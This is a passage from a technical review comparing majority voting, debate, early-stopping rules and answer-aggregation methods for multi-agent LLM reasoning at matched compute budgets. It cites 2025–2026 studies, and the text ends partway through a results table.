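When attempts have a correlation of $\rho = 0.3$, eight of them are equivalent to 2.6 independent ones, and no number of them is equivalent to more than $1/\rho$, or about 3.3. As *Auditing Multi-Agent LLM Reasoning Trees Outperforms Majority Vote and LLM-as-Judge* (2026) points out, the variance never falls below $\rho\,p(1-p)$. Sajjadi Mohammadabadi measured an average correlation of 0.49 among 16 samples from Llama 3.1 8B on multiple-choice questions, so those 16 were equivalent to about two independent samples.

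Samples from the same model are independent on any one question, since the model makes fresh random choices each time, but they correlate across a set of questions because some questions are harder for that model than others. When one sample fails, the question is more likely to be hard, so the next sample is more likely to fail too.

Correlation and convergence to a wrong answer are therefore largely the same problem. *Odds Law* (2026) proves that, for right-or-wrong votes, the chance that the majority is wrong approaches the chance that something the voters share has pushed their individual accuracy below 50% as the number of voters grows. Suppose a model is right 70% of the time on four-fifths of the questions and 20% of the time on the rest. A single sample has an average accuracy of 60%, while the accuracy of a majority vote approaches a limit of 80% as samples are added.

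If the model's accuracy instead varied between 55% and 90% across questions, the samples would still correlate, but a large enough vote would get every question right. The effective count measures how slowly the vote share settles, not whether the vote settles on the correct answer.

Correlation also matters when comparing a vote with one longer attempt. *Attention Tax, Handoff Tax* (2026) uses a simple model in which one shared draw decides the result for every sample with probability $\rho$, and the samples are otherwise independent. If each sample fails with probability $\varepsilon$, below one half, no vote can reduce the failure rate below $\rho\varepsilon$. With a per-sample failure rate of 5.5% and a correlation $\rho$ of 0.12, this lower bound is 0.7%.

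In one of the paper's illustrations, a single agent fails 16% of the time with one unit of budget, and its failure rate approaches 8% as the budget grows. The failure rate of a large vote over one-unit samples has a floor of 16% times the correlation $\rho$. With a large budget, the vote therefore fails less often than a single long attempt only if $\rho$ is below about 0.5.

### Tasks that return a score

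Some problems, such as making a program faster or a design lighter, have no single correct answer. An automatic scorer rates each attempt, and the user keeps the best. *Test-Time Compute Scales Better with Parallel Agent Teams* (Wang, Chen and colleagues, 2026) assumes that scores on these tasks follow a normal distribution with mean $\mu$ and standard deviation $\sigma$.

The best of $N$ independent samples should lie near the level that one sample in $N$ exceeds. The chance that a normal sample lands more than $u$ standard deviations above the mean falls roughly as $e^{-u^2/2}$. Setting this equal to $1/N$ gives $u \approx \sqrt{2\ln N}$. If each sample costs $c$, a budget $B$ buys $B/c$ of them, and

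$$\text{expected best} \approx \mu + \sigma\sqrt{2\ln(B/c)}.$$

Now compare a cheap sample, which costs 1 unit and has mean $\mu_1$ and standard deviation $\sigma_1$, with a better one that costs $c$ units. The costlier sample wins if its lead in average score is larger than what the buyer loses by drawing fewer samples:

$$\mu_2-\mu_1 \;>\; \sigma_1\sqrt{2\ln B}-\sigma_2\sqrt{2\ln(B/c)}.$$

Cost appears only inside a logarithm and a square root, so it has little effect once the budget is large. An increase in the mean raises the predicted result by the same amount at every budget.

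The square-root formula overestimates the expected best score when there are few samples. For two samples, it gives 1.18 standard deviations above the mean, while the true value is 0.56, so the following example uses exact values. Suppose a single agent costs $1 and scores 60 on average, and a communicating team costs $10 and scores 75 on average. Both scores have a standard deviation of 10, and the scale has no upper limit.

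| Budget | Best single agent | Best team | Lead in average score the team needs |
|---|---|---|---|
| $10 | 75.4 (10 agents) | 75.0 (1 team) | 15.4 |
| $100 | 85.1 (100 agents) | 90.4 (10 teams) | 9.7 |
| $1,000 | 92.4 (1,000 agents) | 100.1 (100 teams) | 7.3 |

The team's 15-point lead doesn't quite justify its cost at the smallest budget, but more than justifies it at the larger ones. Wang and colleagues calculate that at a budget of 200 agents, a lead of 0.88 standard deviations is enough to justify a tenfold cost.

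A lower standard deviation can reverse the result. If the members of each team copy one another so closely that all the teams reach similar solutions, the standard deviation of team scores might fall from 10 to 4. The best of ten teams would then score 81.2, below the 85.1 of the best single agent, even though the average team would still score 15 points more than the average agent. Putting the whole budget into one very large team has a related drawback, because a single sample gets no benefit from variation.

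A higher cost per call is a much greater disadvantage on pass-or-fail problems than under the normal model. If a solver costs ten times as much, its log failure probability must be ten times as large to break even. For example, it would need a 97% success rate to match ten calls that each succeed 30% of the time. Under the normal model, the gains from extra samples shrink quickly, so giving up most of them makes little difference.

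Real scores often violate the formula's assumptions. When many attempts fail outright or score just below the maximum, the formula gives a poor estimate of the value of extra samples. In Wang and colleagues' own test, the model correctly predicted for 9 of 12 tasks whether teams or single agents would do better.

### Messages between agents with the same evidence

So far, the team has been just another solver with a price and a success rate. Whether messages can raise that success rate is a separate matter. Sajjadi Mohammadabadi proves that in one sense they cannot, if all the agents start with the same evidence and receive no outside feedback. The proof takes four steps:

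1. An agent's opening message depends only on the question and on the random choices the model makes while writing.
2. Each later message depends on the question, the earlier messages and more random choices. The whole transcript therefore depends only on the question and random choices.
3. The random choices have no connection to the correct answer, just as a roll of the dice has no connection to the solution of an equation.
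4. A perfect reasoner who already has the question would therefore give every possible answer the same probability before and after reading the transcript.

The formal version allows for private evidence too. Let $Y$ be the correct answer, $X_{\text{shared}}$ what all agents know, $X_1,\dots,X_K$ what each agent alone knows, and $H$ the transcript. Writing $I$ for mutual information, the amount that one thing reveals about another,

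$$I(Y;H \mid X_{\text{shared}}) \;\le\; I(Y;X_1,\dots,X_K \mid X_{\text{shared}}).$$

If the private evidence adds nothing to the shared evidence, the right side is zero, so the left side must be zero as well.

Language models, however, are far from perfect reasoners. A perfect reasoner asked for the prime factors of 10,403 would gain nothing from a message containing the answer, 101 and 103, because the number already determines it. But a model that has spent thousands of tokens on trial division could check the message with one multiplication and stop.

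For a bounded model, then, a message can carry the result of finished work. Communication is therefore one way to use computation, and it competes with longer reasoning and more samples. Sajjadi Mohammadabadi states that the theorem does not rank debate against voting at equal cost, which only experiments can do. The factoring example suggests that messages are most likely to help when results are hard to find and easy to check. When a result is hard to check, an agent has little basis for judging it other than how many other agents agree.

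The theorem's conditions also fail on many tool-use tasks. Two agents that receive the same GAIA question but run different searches soon have different evidence. On AIME, by contrast, a Python interpreter only computes results that the problem already determines, so it saves the model work but adds no information in the theorem's sense.

### Corrections and corruptions

Messages can turn wrong answers into right ones and right answers into wrong ones. Suppose that in each round a wrong agent becomes right with probability $a$, the correction rate, and a right agent becomes wrong with probability $b$, the corruption rate. If a share $p_t$ of the agents is right before a round, the expected share afterward is

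$$p_{t+1} = p_t + (1-p_t)\,a - p_t\,b.$$

The gains and losses balance at what Sajjadi Mohammadabadi calls the conformity-to-truth threshold:

$$p^* = \frac{a}{a+b}$$

With a correction rate of 0.2 and a corruption rate of 0.1, the threshold is 67%. A group that starts at 80% gains 4 points from corrections and loses 8 to corruptions, so it falls to 76%. Two more rounds bring it to 73% and then 71%. A group that starts at 50% rises to 55% after one round. The stronger group loses accuracy even though corrections are twice as likely as corruptions, because it starts with four times as many right answers to lose as wrong ones to fix. A protocol that helps a weak model may therefore hurt a strong one.

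The constant rates are a simplification, because a real agent is probably more likely to switch when four others disagree with it than when one does. If the chance of switching rises in proportion to the number of agents that disagree, and right and wrong answers are equally persuasive, the expected gains and losses cancel at every starting accuracy.

These rates are hard to measure because agents can switch answers without any influence from their peers. Suppose agents ignore all messages and answer again, on a question where each fresh answer is right 80% of the time. Four-fifths of the wrong agents will become right. Counting only these switches would make debate look very effective, even though one-fifth of the right agents became wrong and average accuracy did not change. A fair measurement needs a control group that answers again without reading any messages.

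Communication can make the final vote less accurate even when the agents' average accuracy stays the same. In a model where agents randomly copy one another's answers, Sajjadi Mohammadabadi shows that the group eventually agrees, and that its shared answer is right only as often as one agent's first answer. Five independent agents that are each right 60% of the time produce a correct vote 68% of the time, but after enough copying this falls to 60%. On a question where each agent is right 40% of the time, the same copying raises the vote's accuracy from 32% to 40%, because voting independently amplifies a common mistake and copying undoes this.

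Messages between agents cost money, so debate must raise accuracy substantially to match independent sampling on the same budget. Sajjadi Mohammadabadi's three-round debate among five agents used as many tokens as about 22 independent samples. Under his approximation for right-or-wrong questions, agents that start at 60% accuracy must each reach about 70% to match a vote over those samples if their final answers are uncorrelated. If the final answers have a correlation of 0.5, each agent must reach about 80%.

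### Debate as a martingale

Choi, Zhu and Li (2025) argue in *Debate or Vote* that debate alone should not be expected to improve the average agent. In their model, each agent holds a weight for every possible answer. To respond, it picks an answer at random, with probabilities that are on average proportional to the weights. It then reads a round of answers, including its own, and adds 1 to an answer's weight each time that answer appears.

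We can model an agent as an urn with three balls for the right answer and two for the wrong one, so its belief in the right answer is 60%. Five identical agents each answer, then read all five answers and add a matching ball for each. On average, three of the five answers are right, so each urn ends up with six right balls out of ten, and the belief is still 60%.

The general calculation is just as short. If an agent's weights add up to $A$, its belief in the right answer is $p$, and it reads $n$ answers that are each right with probability $p$, then its expected belief after the round is

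$$\frac{pA+np}{A+n} = p.$$

A martingale is a process whose expected next value always equals its current value. A single debate can still raise or lower the belief, but these changes average out to zero. In the example, the belief rises to 80% if all five answers happen to be right and falls to 40% if only one is.

A vote among the five agents is right 68.3% of the time before they read one another's answers and 66.7% after one round, although the average belief is 60% in both cases. The vote gets worse because, at these accuracies, a fall in belief lowers its accuracy more than an equal rise increases it.

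The theorem requires each agent's belief to equal the average belief of the agents it reads, including itself. This holds when identical agents all read one another and, trivially, when no agent reads another. It can fail when agents start with different beliefs or read only some of their peers. In a line of three agents, for example, the end agents read fewer answers than the middle one, so the agents' beliefs soon diverge. Choi and colleagues conjecture that deviations from the condition are small in short debates. In their experiments, average accuracy stayed roughly constant across rounds, and a plain vote usually did as well as debate.

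The more important assumption is that agents only count answers. The model leaves out agents that can read a flawed proof, find the mistake and ignore the conclusion. The result changes if correct answers carry more weight than wrong ones. In the urn example, if each right answer adds 1.5 balls instead of 1, the expected belief after one round rises from 60% to about 65%.

Later papers formalize several sources of such an advantage. *Demystifying Multi-Agent Debate* (2026) proves that belief in the correct answer drifts upward if agents attach confidence scores to their answers and correct answers score higher on average. In *Learning from Self-Debate* (2026), the advantage comes from each agent's private critique of what it has read, which training can push toward the truth. Hu and colleagues proved in 2025 that debate can beat the initial vote under certain conditions, including that some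 agent has already produced a response strongly consistent with the truth. *Efficient Multi-Agent Reasoning via Confidence-Guided Adaptive Debate* (2026) treats that result and the martingale theorem as complementary.

The disagreement is therefore about how real models behave, and there is probably no single answer. *When Debate Helps* (2026) compares two small models against a martingale baseline. Debate among copies of Qwen2.5-3B gained little over a vote, as the theorem predicts, but copies of the newer Qwen3-4B improved from round to round.

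### Three routes to a gain

Sajjadi Mohammadabadi identifies split evidence, outside verification and less correlated errors as conditions under which communication could raise accuracy, without ruling out others.

Communication has its clearest advantage when the evidence is split among agents. Suppose each of three agents sees a different hidden digit, 0 or 1, and the question is whether the sum of the digits is odd. An agent that knows one digit, or even two, can do no better than a coin flip, and no vote among the agents can help, but if all three share their digits, the answer is certain.

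This advantage depends on the agents sharing what they know. If the answer requires six facts and each has a 90% chance of reaching the other agents, all six arrive only 53% of the time. In Sajjadi Mohammadabadi's own test with split evidence, every agent mentioned all its private facts in just 6% of problems. If all the evidence fits into one context, giving it to a single agent avoids the problem. Communication looks most promising for long searches, where agents collect different facts as they work and one agent would need a lot of time and context to collect them all.

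Outside verification helps by blocking bad changes. Without it, the earlier group with 80% accuracy, a correction rate of 0.2 and a corruption rate of 0.1 falls to 76% in one round. If a verifier lets through 90% of changes to a right answer and 10% of changes to a wrong one, the effective rates become 0.18 and 0.01, and the threshold rises from 67% to 95%. The group then improves to 82.8%. The verifier doesn't have to be very good, since this group would still improve if just under 45% of changes to a wrong answer got through.

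A fair comparison, however, must give the independent agents the same verifier. If it can check final answers reliably, communication can add little, because four independent attempts at 80% accuracy include at least one correct answer 99.8% of the time. Communication has more to offer when a tool can check intermediate claims but not the final answer. *ExComm*, for example, uses Python to test contradictory claims while the agents are still working. Catching an error early can also save the cost of finishing an attempt that would have failed.

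Each additional vote helps more when errors are less correlated. If using different models lowers the correlation among five agents from 0.5 to 0.25, the effective number of independent agents rises from 1.7 to 2.5. A plain vote over the same models gets this benefit without any messages, so it is the right baseline for a debate among different models.

Mixing models does not guarantee different mistakes. *Unanimously Bullish* (2026) compared trading calls from Claude, Gemini and DeepSeek models and found an error correlation of 0.96, so the three together were equivalent to 1.03 independent voters. Their majority vote was right 59.9% of the time, compared with the 64.9% expected from independent voters of the same accuracy. In *Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?* (2026), at least one of 15 models answered correctly on 98.4% of the questions, but a majority vote scored 84.3%, below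 the best single model's 90.5%. On average, 87% of the models that got a question wrong chose the same wrong option.

Another problem with creating variety within one model is that an unusual approach is often worse. Nitarach gave the eight voters on the olympiad problems different strategies, such as starting with small cases or working backward. Two mixtures scored 40 out of 50 and an equal split scored 38, all within the normal variation around the original prompt's average of 39.3. The three alternative strategies in the mixture scored 37, 39 and 36 when all eight voters used the same one.

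## Experiments that improve on plain sampling

A plain vote over a fixed number of samples is the easiest baseline to run, but often not the best use of the budget. Before paying for agents that exchange messages while they work, a user can have a judge test each attempt, stop sampling once the vote is settled, give each attempt a different approach, or add a model call that reads the finished attempts.

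### Fifty single calls against one agent

Dong and Shigida studied problems with a reliable judge. They took 216 problems from Codeforces, a site that runs programming contests, choosing problems published after the release of the models they tested. They compared three ways to spend up to $2, or up to 50 model calls, on each problem:

- **Repeated single calls:** each call reads the problem and returns a complete program, without tools or any memory of earlier attempts.
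- **One agent with the whole budget:** the agent runs in SWE-agent, an open framework that gives a model a terminal in which to write, run and debug code.
- **Three agents with a third of the budget each:** the runs are independent, and the problem counts as solved if any of them succeeds.

The single calls solved more problems than either agent set-up at every budget, for every model and at all three difficulty levels. The gap narrowed only slightly as budgets grew. Prompt caching made it cheap for the agents to reread their own context, but they still solved fewer problems, including when the set-ups were compared by number of calls instead of dollars.

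Part of the reason is that SWE-agent makes one tool call per step, so many of an agent's 50 calls go to editing, compiling or testing a file, whereas each call in plain sampling produces a complete program to submit. The agents also tended to stick with bad ideas. Late in a long run, an agent mostly builds on its first choice of algorithm, while a fresh attempt has a new chance to pick the right one. When Dong and Shigida had GPT-4.1 sort the agents' failures, the most common category was an algorithm too slow for the problem, at 19.3%. Another 7.4% were loops of small changes to an approach that did not work.

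On one easier problem, which Claude Sonnet 4 solved in just under 30% of single calls, an agent's cost grew almost quadratically with the number of calls it made. Its chance of success rose more slowly per dollar than that of repeated single calls, which therefore had the better log failure per dollar.

This strategy depends on the Codeforces judge, which accepts or rejects every submission. A problem counts as solved if any submission passes, so the experiment measures pass@k. Without the judge, a buyer would struggle to choose among 50 programs, and voting would be awkward because two correct programs rarely have the same text. The agents could also submit to the judge as often as they liked, so the comparison was fair in this respect.

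Dong and Shigida tested only one agent framework, with models such as OpenAI's o3 and Claude Sonnet 4, both from 2025. Newer agents may waste fewer steps. None of the agents communicated, so the experiment did not test whether communication helps on these problems. It does show that a communicating team would have to beat many cheap fresh attempts, not just a single agent.

### Stopping a vote early

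Most questions have no such judge, so the buyer has to rely on a vote. Taking a fixed number of samples for each vote wastes money on easy questions, because the result is often clear long before the last sample. *On the Overscaling Curse of Parallel Thinking* (2026) describes two standard rules for stopping early.

Adaptive-Consistency draws one sample at a time. After each sample, it estimates the probability that the leading answer is the one the model gives most often, and it stops when that probability passes a threshold, often 95%. At that threshold, it stops after four samples if they all agree. If one early answer differs, the leading answer needs a count of 6 to 1 before sampling stops.

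Early-Stopping Self-Consistency (ESC) draws samples in small batches, such as five at a time, and stops when all the answers in a batch agree. This takes fewer rounds than drawing samples one by one, but if even one answer differs, the user must pay for another full batch.

*Small RL Controller, Large Language Model* (Dai, Zheng et al., 2026) replaces these hand-written rules with a small neural network trained by reinforcement learning. The network takes as input the number of votes for each of the five most common answers, how spread out those votes are, and how many samples the model has drawn. It then either stops or draws one, two or four more samples in parallel. During training, it gains a point if its final answer matches the full 32-sample vote and loses a point otherwise. Small penalties for each sample and each round train it to balance accuracy against cost and waiting time.

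The table shows the results for a 4-billion-parameter Qwen3 model, averaged over AIME 2024, AIME 2025 and the 2025 Harvard–MIT Mathematics Tournament (HMMT).

| Method | Accuracy | Samples per question | Rounds |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fixed vote | 54.8% | 32 | 1 |
| Adaptive-Consistency | 54.8% | 15.3 | 15.3 |
| ESC | 54.4% | 20.3 | 4.1 |
| Learned controller | 54.6% | 10.9 | 2.8 |

The controller cut the number of samples by about two-thirds and lost 0.2 points. It still takes longer than a fixed vote, which runs all its samples at once. If one sample takes two minutes, the fixed vote takes two minutes, the controller about six and Adaptive-Consistency about half an hour. The reduction was smaller with GPT-4.1-nano, where the controller used 17.4 samples in 6.9 rounds and ESC used 26.7 samples in 5.3 rounds.

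These rules are designed to predict the result of the full vote, not to beat it. Dai and colleagues also trained the controller on the correct answers instead of the 32-sample vote. Accuracy fell to 53.7% and the number of samples rose to 17. The controller receives only vote counts, which cannot distinguish a correct majority from a wrong one, so the correct answers added noise to its training.

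Early stopping therefore makes the baseline cheaper but not more accurate. A debate that uses as many tokens as 22 samples costs less than a vote over 32 samples, but about twice as much as an adaptive vote that averages 11. Early stopping helps less when someone has a fixed budget for one hard problem, because sampling continues while the votes are divided.

*Adaptive Self-Consistency* (Huang, Zhang et al., 2026) uses the probabilities a trajectory gives to the possible answers, so each sample carries more information than a single vote. On MMLU-Redux, a multiple-choice test, its rule needed 46% to 96% fewer trajectories than adaptive rules that use only final answers.

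### Cutting off attempts that are still running

The rules so far let every attempt run to the end. *Funnel of Thoughts* (2026) points out that this can waste many tokens, because reasoning models often keep writing long after they have done the useful work. Other methods save tokens within the attempts, and a buyer can combine them with early stopping.

DeepConf, which Fu and colleagues proposed in 2025, cuts off attempts in which the model seems unsure. In the version that Zhang, Ma and colleagues (2026), in *A Single Revision Step Improves Token-Efficient LLM Reasoning*, specify, it works as follows:

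1. The model completes a set of warm-up attempts, for example 64.
2. The program finds the least confident stretch of each one, based on the probabilities the model gave to its likeliest next tokens.
3. It sets a threshold that only the most confident 10% of the warm-up attempts pass.
4. It starts new attempts and cuts each one off as soon as its confidence falls below the threshold.
5. The attempts that pass vote, and more confident attempts get more weight.

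Early-stopping rules try to reproduce the result of the full vote. DeepConf changes the vote by using the model's confidence, which helps only to the extent that the model is less confident when it is wrong. It can therefore be more or less accurate than a plain vote over the same number of attempts. *MARS* (Chen, Li and colleagues, 2026) reports both kinds of vote for three open models on three mathematics contests. Across the nine combinations, DeepConf averaged 85.1% and the plain vote 83.4%. The differences ranged from a gain of 8.7 points for DeepSeek-R1-8B on HMMT to a loss of 4.7 points for Qwen3-next on the same contest.

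MARS stops all the running attempts together once the leading answer looks unlikely to be overtaken. Every 2,048 tokens, it extracts each attempt's current answer, then resumes the attempt as if it had not been interrupted. Stopping once the majority has been stable for a while fails on hard problems, where many attempts start with the same wrong answer and correct it later. On one HMMT problem, 89% of the attempts initially gave a wrong answer. Chen and colleagues found that a method that stops on consensus cut DeepSeek-R1-8B's accuracy on HMMT from 70% to 35%.

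MARS instead estimates how likely each attempt is to change its answer, and assumes that any change will be the worst possible one for the leading answer. An attempt that switches from the leader to the challenger reduces the lead by 2 votes. One that switches from a third answer to the challenger reduces it by 1, and one that leaves the challenger increases it by at least 1.

Suppose 60 attempts favor the leader, 25 the challenger and 15 other answers, so the lead is 35. Of these, 40 of the leader's attempts are still running, each with a 20% chance of switching. So are 15 of the challenger's, with a 40% chance, and 10 of the others, with a 50% chance. The expected damage is

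$$2(40 \times 0.2) - 15 \times 0.4 + 10 \times 0.5 = 15.$$

This is less than 35, so the lead is safe against this challenger. If the leader's attempts had a 60% chance of switching, the damage would be 47 and MARS would continue. MARS runs the same test against every other answer, including one that no attempt has given yet.

With 512 attempts per problem, MARS used 25% to 47% fewer tokens than a plain vote, and adding it to DeepConf saved a further 14% to 29%. Accuracy never fell by more than 0.6 points. MARS, too, aims to reproduce the full vote's answer, whether or not that answer is correct.

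These methods may be unavailable to someone who uses a closed model through an API. DeepConf needs token probabilities, and MARS has to interrupt a chain of reasoning and then resume it. Many providers support neither. Rules that use only final answers work with any model.

### Assigning approaches before solving

Independent attempts also waste money when they repeat the same mistake. *Planned Test-Time Scaling with Coordinated Reasoning Paths* (Wu, Bai and colleagues, 2026) describes a method meant to prevent this by giving each attempt a different approach. A planner model reads the problem and writes four short outlines in one pass, then a second model writes a full solution from each outline. For a game about removing tokens from a stack, the outlines suggested looking for a pattern, using dynamic programming, treating the game as a graph, and using modular arithmetic. For a larger budget,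 the planner writes another four outlines and the process repeats.

None of the four attempts uses another's output, so they are coordinated without communication and can still run at once after a short planning step.

If four independent attempts each succeed 25% of the time, at least one succeeds 68% of the time. If the planner could choose four approaches so that exactly one worked on each problem, that figure would rise to 100%, while the attempts' average accuracy would stay at 25%.

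Real planners get only part of this benefit. Wu and colleagues tested Qwen3 models with 1.7 and 4 billion parameters on five sets of mathematics problems. They also trained a version of the planner with reinforcement learning, rewarding it when at least one of the four solutions was correct. With the trained planner, 32 attempts did better than 64 ordinary samples:

| Model | 64 ordinary samples | 32 planned attempts |
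|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-1.7B | 55.8% | 58.3% |
| Qwen3-4B | 63.8% | 65.1% |

The trained planner raised pass@64 by an average of 6.4 points for the smaller model and 3.6 points for the larger one. The biggest gain on a single benchmark was 13.4 points. Both methods made 64 attempts with the same limit of 10,000 tokens per solution, so the comparison matched attempts but only roughly matched tokens. The outlines use extra tokens, but they are short.

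All these figures are pass@k. Wu and colleagues did not report votes, and variety can help pass@k while hurting a vote. With an untrained 4B planner, Qwen3-4B's single-attempt accuracy fell from 37.2% to 31.6%, although its pass@64 rose from 65.6% to 66.7%. A buyer would gain slightly from this planner with a judge to pick the answer, but might well lose if they had to vote. The trained planner raised single-attempt accuracy to 39.8%. In Nitarach's olympiad experiment, different strategies failed to improve a vote, but the prompts were fixed in advance. A planner that reads each problem first might do better there too.

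### One model reads the finished attempts

A vote uses only the final answer from each attempt. The smallest form of mixture-of-agents uses more of each attempt by adding one call that reads the attempts after they finish.

Hu, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *PaCoRe*, trained an 8-billion-parameter model to combine the conclusions of parallel attempts. In the medium setting, the model makes 16 attempts in parallel, and the program keeps only the conclusion of each. The model then reads the problem with all 16 conclusions, reasons again at length and gives the final answer. The high setting adds a stage in which the conclusions of 32 attempts go into 4 new ones, and the conclusions of those 4 go into the final one. For training, the researchers kept mathematics problems on which fewer than 9 of 24 attempts were right on average, so that copying the majority would usually fail.

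PaCoRe's paper includes the comparison that many others lack, a vote by the same trained model at a similar token count. These are the results on HMMT 2025:

| Method | Generated tokens per problem | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| Vote over 4 attempts | 214,000 | 83.9% |
| PaCoRe, low (4 attempts, then 1) | 243,000 | 88.1% |
| Vote over 16 attempts | 858,000 | 88.7% |
| PaCoRe, medium (16, then 1) | 869,000 | 92.9% |
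| PaCoRe, high (32, then 4, then 1) | 1.8 million | 94.5% |
| Vote over 64 attempts | 3.4 million | 90.2% |
| Vote over 256 attempts | 14 million | 91.7% |

With 16 attempts, the reading step added 4.2 points for about 1% more generated tokens. The medium setting also beat a vote that used 16 times as many tokens. These counts exclude the tokens the last call reads, but 16 short conclusions add little to 869,000 tokens of output. The gain was 3.4 points on AIME 2025 and 1.4 points on IMO-AnswerBench, a set of olympiad problems, again at nearly equal token counts.

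Training also improved the attempts. Before this training, a vote over 16 of the model's attempts scored 85.9% on HMMT, 2.8 points lower than after it. If Hu and colleagues had compared PaCoRe only with the original model, reading would have appeared to add 7 points instead of 4.2.

The trained model also sometimes reached the right answer when every conclusion it read was wrong, which voting could not have done. This became more common as training went on. The untrained model was much worse at using what it read. On LiveCodeBench, a set of programming problems, it tended to ignore the other attempts and solve the problem from scratch, so additional attempts did not help.

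Even in these experiments, the choice of model may matter more than the method. GPT-5 scored 93.2% on HMMT with about 16,000 tokens, while PaCoRe's high setting scored 94.5% with 112 times as many. PaCoRe would be cheaper only if its small model's tokens cost less than 1/112 as much as GPT-5's.

### Letting each attempt revise once

PACER, a method by Zhang and colleagues, lets the model revise the answers from its existing attempts instead of adding a new reader. It starts with DeepConf, which makes 256 attempts at each problem and cuts off most of them early. From the attempts that pass the confidence threshold, PACER builds a short packet with the leading answers, the support for each answer, and an excerpt from the most confident solution that reached it. The model then reviews each remaining attempt once with the packet and either keeps or changes its answer. A confidence-weighted vote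 determines the final answer.

Zhang and colleagues tested two models on AIME, HMMT and the Brown University Math Olympiad, all from 2025, with 30 problems each. Adding up the scores gives a total out of 180:

| Method | DeepSeek model (of 90) | GPT OSS 120B (of 90) | Total (of 180) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Vote over 256 full attempts | 73 | 79 | 152 |
| DeepConf | 77 | 78 | 155 |
| PACER | 79 | 84 | 163 |

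With the same number of attempts, PACER solved 11 more problems than the full vote and generated far fewer tokens. It also solved 8 more than DeepConf, but its revisions used additional tokens. Zhang and colleagues therefore varied the number of attempts with GPT OSS 120B and plotted accuracy against tokens. PACER gave a better trade-off between the two than DeepConf on all three contests.

The source of the gain over DeepConf is less clear. Zhang and colleagues compared PACER with a version in which the attempts revised their answers without the packet. They report that the packet cut revision tokens by 17% to 28% "while maintaining accuracy". If accuracy was about the same without the packet, much of the gain may come from revision itself, with the peers' answers mainly making it shorter.

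### Fifteen kinds of agent over several rounds

*TUMIX* (Chen, Chen and colleagues, 2025), short for Tool-Use Mixture, runs one Gemini model as 15 agents with different instructions and tools. Some only reason in text, others write code or search the web, and several do both. All 15 answer the question, then each reads all the answers and writes a new one. The agents repeat this step, and after the second round a model judges whether they agree well enough to stop. A majority vote chooses the final answer.

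Chen and colleagues gave the baselines the same number of model calls as TUMIX and nearly the same number of tokens. The table shows Gemini 2.5 Pro's results on Humanity's Last Exam (HLE), a very hard test across many subjects; GPQA Diamond, a set of graduate-level science questions; and two years of AIME.

| Method | HLE | GPQA Diamond | AIME 2024–25 |
|---|---|---|---|
| One attempt | 21.6% | 84.6% | 87.3% |
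| Majority vote, one kind of agent | 28.4% | 84.9% | 94.3% |
| Shared answers, one kind of agent | 29.0% | 86.1% | 95.0% |
| Shared answers, three kinds | 30.2% | 86.6% | 95.3% |
| Shared answers, 15 kinds (TUMIX) | 32.3% | 87.9% | 96.7% |

When all the agents were of one kind, sharing answers added only 0.6 to 1.2 points to the score of a vote. Most of the gain came from mixing agents with different tools. But mixing alone does not seem to explain it, because two other baselines that used several kinds of agent without repeated sharing scored 29.1% and 29.5% on HLE. Those baselines used smaller selections of agents, so a vote over all 15 kinds at the full budget would have been a cleaner test.

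Sharing improved the average answer but reduced variety. On HLE, the average agent's accuracy rose from 21.1% in the first round to 28.7% in the second and 32.4% in the sixth. Over the same rounds, the share of questions on which at least one agent was right fell from 51.9% to 33.9%, because the agents gradually settled on one answer and often abandoned a correct one. A buyer with a reliable judge would do better to select from the 15 first-round answers than to run more rounds.

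Most of the improvement came in the early rounds, so later rounds added little for their cost. On GPQA, average accuracy fell after the second round. Using a model to judge when to stop kept nearly the same accuracy with 49% of the calls and about 46% of the tokens. The judge needed a minimum of two rounds because it otherwise stopped too early.

### Searching through long attempts

A model can't practically read every attempt in full when each one contains hundreds of searches and web pages, because eight such attempts can exceed its context. The final answers alone fit easily, but they leave out the evidence that would show which one is right.

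In *Agentic Aggregation for Parallel Scaling of Long-Horizon Agentic Tasks*, Lee, Yen and colleagues (2026) instead give the model that reads the attempts tools for inspecting them. Their system, AggAgent, starts with the eight final answers and looks for disagreements. It can then search any attempt for a keyword or open a range of steps, for example to check whether a web page supported a claim. It writes its own final answer when it has enough evidence.

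Lee and colleagues tested it on six tasks with three open models, using the same model for the attempts and the reader. Only HLE and two versions of BrowseComp, a set of hard web-search questions, have a single short answer that a vote can count. The results below are averages over those three tasks.

| Model | One attempt | Majority vote over 8 | Most confident of 8 | One call reads 8 answers | AggAgent |
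|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GLM-4.7-Flash | 33.8% | 39.5% | 50.3% | 52.3% | 54.9% |
| Qwen3.5-122B | 46.1% | 52.6% | 62.1% | 61.9% | 63.8% |
| MiniMax-M2.5 | 53.4% | 61.0% | 68.2% | 67.2% | 69.6% |

AggAgent beat the vote by 9 to 15 points. The model reports its confidence in each answer, and taking the most confident one recovered 70% to 85% of that lead at almost no extra cost. For the strongest model, AggAgent's lead over the most confident answer was 1.3 points, or about two questions in 150. A plain vote is therefore a weak baseline on these search questions, and beating it alone is weak evidence for a communication method.

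Reading the attempts with AggAgent helped more on long answers, which a vote cannot combine. On difficult medical questions from HealthBench, MiniMax-M2.5 scored 9.7 with one attempt, 8.8 with the most confident of eight attempts and 24.5 with AggAgent. Choosing one attempt discards findings from the others that a good report could include.

Every method started from the same eight attempts, but total costs differed. AggAgent added 5.7% to the cost of those attempts, which is less than half the cost of a ninth attempt. Reading only the final answers added 3.7%. Summarizing each attempt beforehand added 41% and gave a lower average score than either. AggAgent also adds to the waiting time, since it cannot start until the slowest attempt has finished.

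Lee and colleagues then used MiniMax-M2.5 to read the attempts of the weaker GLM-4.7-Flash. The average score was higher than when GLM read its own attempts, and on one version of BrowseComp it exceeded GLM's pass@8, which a method that only selects among GLM's answers cannot do. Tripling the price of the reading model would raise the total cost by only about 11%.

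## Debate and mixture-of-agents against voting at matched budgets

Debate and multi-layer mixture-of-agents spend part of their budget on repeatedly reading other agents' answers. Several groups have tested whether this raises accuracy more than extra votes would. In most of their experiments, voting matched or beat communication at lower cost. Communication did better in a few, usually by one to three points.

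### Voting on the debaters' first answers

In the simplest test, Choi and colleagues had five copies of a small model answer each question and took a majority vote over these opening-round answers. They compared this with a second vote, taken after the agents had exchanged answers for two, three or five rounds. In the decentralized version of the debate, every agent reads all the others' latest answers. In the sparse version, each agent reads only some of them. In the centralized version, one agent reads them all and writes the updated answer.

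The table gives average accuracy over seven benchmarks, which cover arithmetic, grade-school word problems, medicine, formal logic, two kinds of common-sense questions, and predicting which chatbot reply people preferred.

| Method | Qwen2.5-7B | Llama 3.1 8B |
|---|---|---|
| One agent | 72.0% | 62.0% |
| Vote over five first answers | 76.9% | 72.4% |
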